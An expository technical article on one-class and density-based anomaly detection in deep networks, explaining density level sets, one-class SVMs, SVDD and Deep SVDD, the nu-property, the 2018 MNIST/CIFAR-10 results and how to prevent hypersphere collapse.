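# One-class and density-based anomaly detection in deep networks: what it assumes about normal data and when those assumptions hold

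## What do these detectors assume about normal data?

Anomaly detection identifies observations that do not fit an established pattern, such as fraudulent payments, damaged factory parts and network intrusions. Known anomalies are usually too few and too varied to learn from, so most detectors learn from ordinary examples alone and flag whatever departs from them. One-class methods draw a boundary around the ordinary examples, while density-based methods estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. Since about 2017, most one-class work on images has used deep neural networks, according to the survey *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021). Such a network maps each input to a vector of numbers, called its representation, and the detector often works on those vectors instead of the raw input.

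Image classifiers show why such a detector is useful. A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, so a network trained only on cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may still label the airplane with confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. The classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag the noise before anyone acts on the label.

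Normal data are the inputs that the detector should accept, here the digits. "Normal" does not mean Gaussian. An anomaly, or unfamiliar input, is an input that lies in a low-probability region of the normal data's distribution. The detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for less normal inputs, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of anomalies that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

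Researchers mostly compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The formula in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) counts ties as one half, so a detector that gives every input the same score gets 50%, which is chance. Below 50%, the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalies, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes. In the noise experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel used low confidence as the anomaly score and got an AUROC of 90%. The network was far too confident about noise, but it was usually even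 more confident about digits.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice, because AUROC does not account for how rare anomalies are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%, and one input in a thousand is an anomaly. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 anomalies and 4,995 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

### The normal region as a level set

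The standard formal statement of the problem comes from Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Normal data follow a distribution $P^+$ with density $p^+$ on a data space $\mathcal{X}$ inside $\mathbb{R}^D$, the space of vectors with $D$ real entries. The anomalies are the points where the density is at most some threshold $\tau \geq 0$:

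$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : p^+(x) \leq \tau\}.$$

The points above the threshold form a density level set. To choose the threshold, one fixes a tolerated false alarm rate $\alpha$ and takes the smallest level set that holds a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

$$C_\alpha = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : p^+(x) > \tau_\alpha\}.$$

For a standard Gaussian variable and $\alpha = 0.05$, this set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and $\tau_\alpha$ is the density at its endpoints, about 0.058.

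The word "smallest" is needed because infinitely many sets hold 95% of the probability, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) stress in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a standard normal distribution, one such set is everything above −1.645. Another is the whole line except the interval from −0.063 to 0.063, which would turn the most common values into anomalies. Requiring the least volume rules out both sets and leads back to a density threshold. If a set includes a region of low density and leaves out a region of higher density, swapping regions of equal probability keeps the total probability the same and reduces the volume. No such swap is possible once every included point has a higher density than every excluded one.

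Ruff and colleagues define the concentration assumption as the existence of a threshold $\tau \geq 0$ for which the set of non-anomalous points, $\{x : p^+(x) > \tau\}$, is non-empty and small, typically in Lebesgue measure (ordinary volume in $D$ dimensions). The full range of normal values can still be unbounded. For example, a standard Gaussian variable can take any real value, but about 95% of its probability lies within ±1.96. The assumption does not require anomalies to be concentrated.

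Taken literally, this is easy to satisfy, since raising $\tau$ far enough leaves only a tiny region around the peak of the density. A usable detector needs $C_\alpha$ itself to be small at an $\alpha$ its operator can accept.

Ruff and colleagues also describe the assumption as one about boundedness, which every probability distribution on $\mathbb{R}^D$ satisfies. Balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on around the origin grow to cover the whole space, so their probabilities approach 1, and for any $\alpha > 0$ some ball has probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is true even of distributions that often produce extreme values. The region where the density exceeds $\tau > 0$ also always has finite volume, at most $1/\tau$, because the total probability is 1. The assumption therefore restricts the data only by requiring the volume to be small, and a volume is small only in comparison with some other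 volume.

### Anomalies are spread out

The comparison comes from a second assumption, about where anomalies fall. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) made this assumption explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They define $h$ as the density of the data relative to a reference distribution $\mu$, and call a point $x$ anomalous if $h(x) \leq \rho$, where $\rho$ is a threshold. Changing $\mu$ changes $h$, so the choice of $\mu$ is part of the definition of an anomaly. Many popular methods implicitly assume that $\mu$ is uniform.

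What $\mu$ stands for becomes clear from an equivalence that they prove. Mix normal data with artificial anomalies from $\mu$, in a ratio of $\rho$ artificial points to each normal one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point $x$ from the mixture is normal is

$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. Thresholding the density is therefore the best possible classifier against anomalies that follow $\mu$. With a uniform $\mu$, it is the best classifier against anomalies that are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the data space.

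Under this uniform prior, "small" means small relative to the data space. If the data space has volume $V$, the miss rate is the volume of $C_\alpha$ divided by $V$. For the Gaussian interval of length 3.92, the detector misses about 20% of anomalies if the data space runs from −10 to 10, and about 2% if it runs from −100 to 100. The concentration assumption therefore means that normal data occupy a small fraction of the space where anomalies could appear.

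Real anomalies need not follow the uniform distribution. A fraudster who imitates ordinary payments puts anomalies inside the normal region, and the volume calculation does not show how many of them will go undetected. When something is known about likely anomalies, such as a machine's typical failure modes, Ruff and colleagues recommend including it in the prior, and expect better detection if the knowledge is accurate. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) explicitly assumes that $h$ is not constant, because a constant $h$ would mean that normal data and the reference distribution are the same and no threshold could separate them.

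The equivalence also suggests training a classifier to separate normal data from generated uniform noise. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), filling a high-dimensional space would take enormous amounts of noise. In the paper's experiments, this problem did not seem to affect deep image detectors when natural images replaced the noise.

### From samples to a boundary

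In practice, $p^+$ is unknown, so the detector has to work from a finite sample. A density-based method uses the sample to compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ and set the threshold. With 1,000 training inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, it sets the threshold so that the 50 inputs with the lowest estimated density fall at or below it. The anomaly score is usually $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, which increases as the estimated density decreases.

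The simplest estimate is a Gaussian fit. It uses the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data to score a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance, $(x-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-m)$, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. This score is the negative log density of the fitted Gaussian, up to a constant and a factor of one half. Its level sets are always single ellipsoids, even when the data form two separate crescents, as in a toy example from Ruff and colleagues.

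Kernel density estimation avoids committing to a shape. It places a small bump $K$, often itself a Gaussian, on each of the $n$ training points and averages them:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n w^D}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{w}\right).$$

The width $w$ controls the smoothing, so a single width suits data with one scale but blurs data with several. The dimension $D$ is a bigger problem, because the sample size needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with $D$.

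Normalising flows are the main deep alternative that still yields an exact density. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension, and training adjusts $f$ so that the $z$ vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of $x$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula, here in the one-step form that *Generative Models* (2026) uses:

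$$p_x(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

$J_f(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches a small volume around $x$, as *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains. A small box around $x$ and its image around $z$ hold the same probability, so if the image is three times as large, the density at $x$ is three times the density at $z$. For a network of several layers, the determinant is the product of the layers' determinants. Designers choose layers with triangular Jacobians because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries.

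All three methods estimate the density everywhere, although the detector needs only one contour of it. Ruff and colleagues argue against this because a full density amounts to the whole family of level sets, one for every $\alpha$, and the detector uses only one. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, with limited data, one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards a narrower one. In the Gaussian example, the threshold is 0.058 and the true density at zero is 0.40. An estimate of 0.30 or 0.50 at zero would be poor, but it would still put zero on the correct side of the boundary. Errors matter only when they put a point on the wrong side of the threshold, which happens mostly where the density is already close to it. One-class methods try to find the boundary directly. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional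 Distribution*, looked for a "simple" region such that a new normal input falls outside it with at most a preset probability. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) does something similar with a hypersphere in a network's representation space.

The saving is possible but not guaranteed. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* shows that the simple procedure of thresholding a density estimate can learn a level set at the best achievable rate. A one-class method gains most when its boundary has a simple shape that suits the data, and that fit is a further assumption.

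### Clean data, stable data and a suitable representation

So far the training sample has come from $P^+$ alone. Perera and colleagues build this into their definition of one-class classification: all training data are normal. Contamination is the presence of unlabelled anomalies in the training data, so that the sample really comes from a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^+ + \eta\,P^-,$$

where $P^-$ is the distribution of anomalies and $\eta$ the contamination rate. It arises easily, for instance when a machine has already begun to wear out while engineers record its "healthy" behaviour. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write that the clean-data assumption rarely holds in practice.

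Normal data must also be stationary, meaning that $P^+$ is the same in use as in training. New lighting or a recording device from another manufacturer is enough to break this assumption. Such a change in the distribution of normal data is called a distribution shift, and it can push acceptable inputs across the detector's fixed boundary.

The last assumption is that distance or density, in the detector's chosen representation, reflects how familiar a point is. Yet measuring the same data on a different scale can change which points count as anomalies. Suppose payments from an account have a median of £100 and their natural logarithms follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. Measured in pounds, the smallest set holding 95% of payments runs from about £2.60 to £519. On the logarithmic scale, it runs from about £14 to £710. A £5 payment is therefore an anomaly only on the logarithmic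 scale, and a £600 payment only in pounds. Both densities are exactly right, but the change of scale multiplies the density by a Jacobian factor that varies from point to point, which changes how the payments rank. This is why Le Lan and Dinh argue that density-based detection rests on prior knowledge, which its users should state.

The right representation depends on the kind of anomaly. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies, which differ from normal data in texture or other local detail, from semantic anomalies, which differ in what the input depicts or means. A cut in the weave of a carpet or a typing error in a word is low-level, while a dog among cats or a review posted under the wrong product is semantic. A semantic anomaly can still be close to normal data pixel by pixel. For example, a white cat can resemble a white dog more than it resembles other cats. Detecting the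 dog therefore requires features that capture what distinguishes cats from other animals. Perera and colleagues say such features should be compact, so that images of the same class land close together, and descriptive, so that images of different classes land apart. With only normal data, one can directly check compactness but not descriptiveness.

Li and colleagues show how descriptiveness can fail. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance in its representation space to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the representations of dogs were close to those of cats. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish the two. The representation was learned for classification rather than anomaly detection, but training a one-class network only on normal data doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes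 a dog either.

A detector may also make poor use of helpful features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a much broader collection of photographs. When they restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from normal ones, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing those directions required access to the unfamiliar images, which a detector in use does not have. In one network, the directions that helped most with one set worsened detection of the others.

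## How does a hypersphere objective learn a boundary around normal data?

Deep SVDD draws a sphere around the representations of normal data and trains the network to make that sphere small. It takes most of its mathematics from two 1999 methods that use a fixed mapping instead of a trained network.

### A plane and a sphere

The one-class support vector machine is the method with which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues looked for their simple region around normal data. It maps each input $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The method never computes $\Phi(x)$ itself. It needs only the dot products between mapped points, and a function called a kernel supplies those directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

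$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $w$ sets how quickly it falls.

Since $k(x,x)=1$, every mapped point lies at distance 1 from the origin. An input far from all the training data has a dot product close to 0 with each of them, and so does the origin. The origin can therefore stand in for anomalies. The method looks for a hyperplane that separates the mapped training data from the origin and lies as far from it as possible:

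$$\min_{u,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|u\|^2 - b + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle u,\Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge b-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The vector $u$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, whose distance from the origin is $b/\|u\|$. The slack $\xi_i$ is positive if $x_i$ is on the wrong side of the hyperplane. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on slack. A small $\nu$ penalizes slack heavily, so few training points fall on the wrong side.

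The optimal $u$ is a weighted average of the mapped training points, so the detector accepts $x$ when

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x,x_i) \ \ge\ b.$$

The weights $a_i$ sum to 1, and each lies between 0 and $1/(\nu n)$. The weighted sum of kernels resembles a kernel density estimate with unequal weights. At $\nu=1$, every weight must equal $1/n$, so the sum is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) point out this connection in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*. For smaller $\nu$, training points strictly inside the boundary get zero weight. The points with positive weight, which lie on the boundary or outside it, are the support vectors.

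Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and $\nu=0.05$. No weight can exceed 0.02, so at least 50 points need a positive weight for the weights to sum to 1. Every point strictly outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most 50 points can be outside. In general, $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share of support vectors, which is called the $\nu$-property.

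Support vector data description (SVDD) uses a sphere instead of a hyperplane. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, looked for the sphere of least volume around the data, and the version with slack is

$$\min_{c,\,R,\,\xi}\ \ R^2 + \frac{\xi_1+\dots+\xi_n}{\nu n} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Phi(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The optimal centre $c$ is again a weighted average of the mapped training points, with the same limits on the weights. SVDD picks the weights that maximise

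$$\sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,x_i) - \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

while the one-class support vector machine picks those that minimise half of the second sum. With a Gaussian kernel the first sum always equals 1, so both methods arrive at the same weights. They also arrive at the same boundary. The squared distance from the centre is $1 - 2f(x) + \|c\|^2$, which is small exactly when $f(x)$ is large. Geometrically, all mapped inputs lie on one unit sphere, and a plane cuts the same caps from it as a second sphere does.

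In the original data space, the boundary is a contour of $f$. Because $f$ is made up of many small bumps, the contour can bend or break into separate pieces and does not have to resemble a sphere. The kernel method can therefore follow the two crescents that a single Gaussian cannot fit well.

Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, showed that the SVDD problem becomes convex if one optimises over $R^2$ instead of $R$. The optimal centre is then unique, but sometimes every radius in an interval is equally good, in which case their software takes the midpoint. They also showed that at $\nu=1$ a radius of zero is optimal and the centre is the mean of the mapped data.

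### Does the boundary approach the true level set?

The $\nu$-property concerns only how many points the boundary leaves out. It doesn't guarantee that the accepted region is the smallest one possible, which is what a density level set requires. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, settled the question for the Gaussian kernel. They wrote the method as the minimisation of

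$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-f(x_i)) + \lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where the norm penalises functions that are large or vary rapidly, and $\lambda$ takes over the role of $\nu$. They then let the sample grow and the kernel width shrink towards zero, but not too fast, while $\lambda$ stayed fixed. In that limit the average becomes an expectation over normal data and the norm becomes an ordinary integral of $f^2$. What remains is

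$$\min_f \int \Big[\,p^+(x)\max(0,\,1-f(x)) + \lambda f(x)^2\,\Big]\,dx,$$

which one can solve separately at each $x$. As long as $f(x)$ is below 1, raising it by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the first term by $p^+(x)\,\delta$ and raises the second by about $2\lambda f(x)\,\delta$. The two balance at $f(x) = p^+(x)/(2\lambda)$. Once $f(x)$ reaches 1 the first term is already zero, and going higher only adds to the penalty. The limit is therefore

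$$f(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{p^+(x)}{2\lambda},\ 1\right).$$

The fitted function follows the density wherever the density is below $2\lambda$ and is flat everywhere else. Its contours below the plateau are density level sets, so the method is a consistent estimator of any level set with a threshold below $2\lambda$. This only partly follows Vapnik's principle, because the method does not estimate the shape of the density's peaks but still has to estimate the whole low-density region.

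For the theorem, Vert and Vert assume that the density is bounded and that all the data lie in a bounded region, which excludes even a Gaussian. Their error bound also shrinks slowly in high dimension. Under the most favourable smoothness condition they consider, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data in one dimension and about 131,000 times in ten. It is an upper bound, so the actual error may fall faster.

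The results can be poor with realistic samples. Thomas and colleagues used $\nu$ to control the coverage for a mixture of Gaussians and found that no kernel width approximated the smallest set holding 95% of the probability well. A small width overfits and a large one underfits. However, the fitted function was accurate in the tail when they chose a larger $\nu$ (0.4 in one illustration). They therefore recommend fitting with a larger $\nu$, choosing the threshold so that 95% of held-out data pass, and averaging over several random splits. Choosing the threshold this way also produces nested regions, so an input that passes at 90% coverage also passes at 95%. Refitting the standard method with a different $\nu$ doesn't guarantee this.

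Their procedure selects the kernel width that gives the smallest accepted volume, which they estimate by scattering random points over a box around the data. In high dimension almost none of these points land in the accepted region, so Thomas and colleagues limit such criteria to about ten dimensions. Beyond that, a user without labelled anomalies has little basis for choosing the width. Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, still list sensitivity to parameters as an unsolved problem for these methods. They also credit the methods with needing no strong assumptions about the data's distribution, but a wrong width can harm detection as much as assuming the wrong distribution.

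### Replacing the kernel with a network

Kernel methods are hard to use on large image datasets, partly because training uses a table of kernel values for every pair of examples. A million training images give a trillion entries, and at $\nu=0.1$ the finished detector has to store at least 100,000 of the images as support vectors. Approximations reduce the computation and memory needed, but the Gaussian kernel still compares inputs by plain distance in whatever features it receives. Irrelevant features, or features with a wide range of values, can dominate such distances and mask anomalies, according to the review by Ruff and colleagues. For images, better features have to be designed by hand or learned.

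Deep SVDD learns them. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced $\Phi$ with a neural network $\phi(\,\cdot\,;\mathcal{W})$, whose weights $\mathcal{W}$ consist of one matrix $W^\ell$ for each of $L$ layers. Earlier deep detectors mostly trained a network for some other task, such as reconstructing its input, and used the error as an anomaly score. In Deep SVDD the training objective is itself a description of normal data. Its soft-boundary form is

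$$\min_{R,\,\mathcal{W}}\ R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\!\big(0,\ \|\phi(x_i;\mathcal{W})-c\|^2 - R^2\big) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2 .$$

The first term shrinks the sphere. The second penalizes each training point outside the sphere by its excess squared distance, which is the SVDD slack written out. The third is weight decay, which discourages large network weights by penalizing the sum of their squares.

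Kernel SVDD fits the centre of the sphere to mapped points whose positions are set by the kernel. Deep SVDD instead fixes the centre before training, and the network learns to move the points towards it. The problem is no longer convex, so training finds a local minimum that depends on the starting weights.

Ruff and colleagues also propose a simpler objective for training sets that consist mostly of normal data. They call it One-Class Deep SVDD:

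$$\min_{\mathcal{W}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i;\mathcal{W})-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2 .$$

It has no radius and no $\nu$, and every training point contributes its squared distance from the centre. With either objective, the anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance under the trained weights $\mathcal{W}^*$,

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x;\mathcal{W}^*)-c\|^2 .$$

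The soft-boundary version uses the final $R^2$ as its threshold, but the one-class version needs a threshold set separately, for example from held-out normal data and a tolerated false alarm rate. Scoring an input takes one pass through the network, and the detector stores no training examples.

In the 2018 experiments, training went as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal images. An autoencoder is a network whose first half, the encoder, compresses an input into a short vector and whose second half reconstructs the input from it.
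2. Discard the second half and use the encoder's weights as the starting weights of the Deep SVDD network. This network has no bias terms (constants added within a layer), a precaution against hypersphere collapse, in which every input ends up at the centre.
3. Pass the training data through the network once, and fix $c$ at the mean of the outputs.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent on small batches. For the soft-boundary objective, hold $R$ fixed for five passes through the data, then recompute the best $R$ for the current representations and repeat.

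Ruff and colleagues alternate between updating the weights and the radius because the two can differ greatly in scale, so a single step size would work poorly for one of them. Other choices of centre gave similar results, but a centre near the network's initial outputs made training faster and more stable. They trained the weights for 150 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and another 100 at $10^{-5}$.

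### What ν controls

The $\nu$-property also holds for the soft-boundary objective, and the proof shows how to compute the radius. Hold the weights fixed, write $d_i$ for the squared distance of training point $i$ from the centre, and write $r$ for $R^2$. The part of the objective that depends on the radius is

$$J(r) = r + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,d_i-r).$$

If $r$ grows slightly, the first term grows at rate 1. Each point with $d_i>r$ saves $1/(\nu n)$ per unit of growth. The slope of $J$ to the right of $r$ is therefore

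$$1 - \frac{\#\{i: d_i>r\}}{\nu n}.$$

At a minimizing $r$, this slope can't be negative, or a larger sphere would be better. So at most $\nu n$ points lie strictly outside, which proves the upper bound. If the minimizing $r$ is positive, shrinking it slightly also puts the points on the boundary outside, so the slope to the left is $1-\#\{i:d_i\ge r\}/(\nu n)$. This slope can't be positive, or a smaller sphere would be better, so at least $\nu n$ points lie on or outside the boundary. If the minimizing $r$ is zero, all $n$ points lie on or outside the boundary, so the lower bound still holds.

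Take ten training points. Eight of them have squared distances that run from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the other two have squared distances of 2.0 and 9.0. Set $\nu=0.2$, so that $\nu n=2$. For any $r$ between 0.9 and 2.0, two points lie outside and

$$J(r) = r + \tfrac12\big[(2.0-r)+(9.0-r)\big] = 5.5 .$$

Every squared radius $r$ from 0.9 to 2.0 is optimal, because the radius cancels out of the objective in this range. The objective is higher on either side, at 5.55 for $r=0.8$ and 6 for $r=3$. Two points fall outside the sphere throughout the range, except at exactly 2.0, where one of them sits on the boundary. Chang and colleagues found such an interval for kernel SVDD, and their midpoint rule would give a squared radius of 1.45 here.

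With $\nu=0.25$, the product $\nu n$ is 2.5, which is not a whole number, so the optimum is the single value 0.9. At that value, 20% of the points lie outside the boundary and 30% lie on or outside it, so $\nu$ falls between the two fractions.

The proof holds whether or not the network has learned useful features, because for any set of distances the best $R^2$ leaves a share of about $\nu$ beyond it. The $\nu$-property is therefore no evidence that the detector can recognise anomalies. It also covers only the training points, which training has pulled towards the centre. New normal inputs may land further out, so the false alarm rate in use can exceed $\nu$. Thomas and colleagues state mild conditions under which the share of points outside the boundary of a one-class support vector machine with a fixed kernel converges to $\nu$ as the sample grows. Ruff and colleagues prove no such limit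 for a trained network, so it is safer to set the threshold on held-out data.

### Which points shape the network

The one-class objective is the soft-boundary objective with $\nu=1$. In this case, any radius is optimal if no point lies inside the sphere, and $J$ reduces to the average squared distance from the center. Chang and colleagues' zero-radius result is the kernel counterpart.

In the example, the squared distances add up to 15.4, so the single value of 9.0 makes up 58% of the loss. That point has a smaller share of the pull on the representations, because the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance. It lies at distance 3 from the centre and the ten distances add up to about 10.2, so it exerts 29% of the total pull, compared with 10% if all points pulled equally.

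The soft boundary lets some points stay outside, which protects the radius from such a point but not the network's weights. If the last squared distance were 900 instead of 9.0, the best squared radius would still be anything from 0.9 to 2.0. But points inside the sphere incur no penalty, so they exert no pull on the weights. Until the radius next changes, the network learns only from the two points outside, and the furthest one, at 9.0, exerts 68% of the pull.

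Some variants of kernel SVDD deal with extreme points by weighting the penalties. Hussein and Anwar describe one variant that gives more weight to points in dense neighbourhoods and another that gives less weight to points far from most of the data.

Why should a network that pulls normal data together leave anomalies further out? Ruff and colleagues argue that it can only map all normal examples close to the centre by extracting what they have in common. A standard identity makes the argument more exact. The average squared distance from $c$ splits into two parts:

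$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 = \|\bar\phi-c\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi\|^2,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the mean representation. Since $c$ starts out as that mean, the first part is zero when training begins. What remains is the total variance of the representations. Apart from weight decay, the one-class objective rewards the network for computing features that barely vary across normal data.

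A simple example shows what such features detect. Suppose a factory measures the length and brightness of its bolts, which vary independently. Length has a standard deviation of 0.1 and brightness has one of 10. Suppose also that the network can compute only one weighted sum of the two, with squared weights that add up to 1. The sum with the least variance is length alone, and the average anomaly score, which is the squared distance from the centre, is then 0.01. A bolt that is 1 unit too long scores about 1, a hundred times the average, but a bolt with abnormal brightness gets an ordinary score because the network has learned to ignore brightness.

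Deep SVDD therefore detects an anomaly if the anomaly changes a feature that is nearly constant in normal data and that the network still computes. The objective has no term for anomalies, so training cannot select for the constant features that anomalies change. In the toy case, the constraint on the weights kept the length feature in the representation. A real network has no such constraint, and which features it keeps depends on its architecture and starting weights.

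### The 2018 experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They treated each class in turn as normal and trained a network only on that class, using about 6,000 images for an MNIST class and 5,000 for a CIFAR-10 class. The network then scored a test set of 10,000 images from all ten classes. About nine in ten test images were anomalies.

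The networks were small even for 2018, with two convolutional layers and 32 outputs for the digits, and three convolutional layers and 128 outputs for the photographs. Ruff and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They compared their method with kernel density estimation, the kernel one-class support vector machine (equivalent to SVDD here), and isolation forest, which scores an input by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest. These three methods used a compressed version of the pixels that kept at least 95% of the variance. The comparison also included two deep methods, an autoencoder scored by its reconstruction error and AnoGAN, which searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce.

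Averaged over the ten classes, the AUROCs were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel one-class SVM / SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| AnoGAN | 91.3% | 61.8% |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 93.5% | 63.3% |
| One-Class Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |

On the digits, One-Class Deep SVDD had the highest score for eight classes, tied for one and lost only on the digit 0. Its largest gain over the kernel method was on the digit 5, where AUROC rose from 77.1% to 88.5%. Ruff and colleagues gave the kernel method some advantage by choosing its width using labelled test images and reporting the better of two values of $\nu$. They also reported the better of two values of $\nu$ for soft-boundary Deep SVDD.

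On the photographs, the learned features did no better on average than a density estimate on compressed pixels. One-Class Deep SVDD scored highest for automobiles, cats, dogs and horses, and kernel density estimation for deer, frogs and trucks. With birds as the normal class, One-Class Deep SVDD reached 50.8%, practically chance. The results also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points for airplanes.

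The one-class objective did slightly better than the soft boundary on both collections. Ruff and colleagues suggest this may be because the training sets contained no anomalies, so there was no reason to leave any points outside the sphere. Another possible reason is that at $\nu=0.01$, only about two images in a batch of 200 lie outside a freshly computed sphere, and apart from weight decay, only those images contribute to the update. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

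Ruff and colleagues looked at the images that kernel density estimation ranked as most normal to see why it did well on deer, frogs and trucks. These classes seemed to have strong global structure. Most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and the deer and frog pictures have similar colours overall. A density estimate on whole images can pick up this structure directly. The convolutional network applies filters to patches of five by five pixels and then pools neighbouring responses, which favours local detail. Ruff and colleagues conclude that local features may be the wrong choice for these classes and that the architecture matters, but they base this on how the pictures look rather than on a comparison of architectures. If they are right, the street-and-sky layout explains much of the density estimate's 76.0% on trucks, and a truck photographed in a field could score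 as an anomaly.

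## What stops the network from mapping every input to the same point?

Deep SVDD trains a network to produce features that barely vary across normal data. In hypersphere collapse, the network maps every input to the centre $c$, which reduces the distance term of the loss to its minimum of zero. New inputs then also score zero, whether or not they are normal, and detection is at chance. Because collapse minimises the distance term, something else has to prevent it.

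### Three routes to a constant

Ruff and colleagues proved three propositions. Each describes a way a network can produce a constant and leads to a design rule.

If all the weights are zero, each layer multiplies its input by zero and the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every input. If the centre is also $c_0$, the distances, the best radius and the weight decay are all zero, so no other solution has a lower loss. If training could move the centre as well as the weights, it would probably reach this solution. The centre must therefore stay fixed at a point other than $c_0$. In a network without bias terms and with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, $c_0$ is the zero vector. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) still uses a fixed, non-zero centre for this reason.

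The rule is to leave bias terms out of every layer, because a bias can let the network map every input to the centre $c$, wherever $c$ is. For example, if the final layer computes $\phi(x) = Wz(x) + b$ from the previous layer's output $z(x)$, setting $W=0$ and $b=c$ sends every input to $c$. Weight decay doesn't discourage this, because it penalises only the weights. A bias in an earlier layer can have the same effect if later layers turn the constant it produces into $c$.

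A unit with a bounded activation, such as the sigmoid, can act as a bias. Suppose a feature lies between 0.5 and 2 for every training input. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 20 on that feature and zero on the rest outputs between 0.99995 and 1 for all of those inputs, and the next layer can use this near-constant as a bias. At the weight decay used in the 2018 experiments, a weight of 20 adds only 0.0002 to the loss. The network should therefore use activations that have no bound, or none except zero, such as ReLU. A ReLU unit stuck at its bound outputs zero, which cannot replace a bias.

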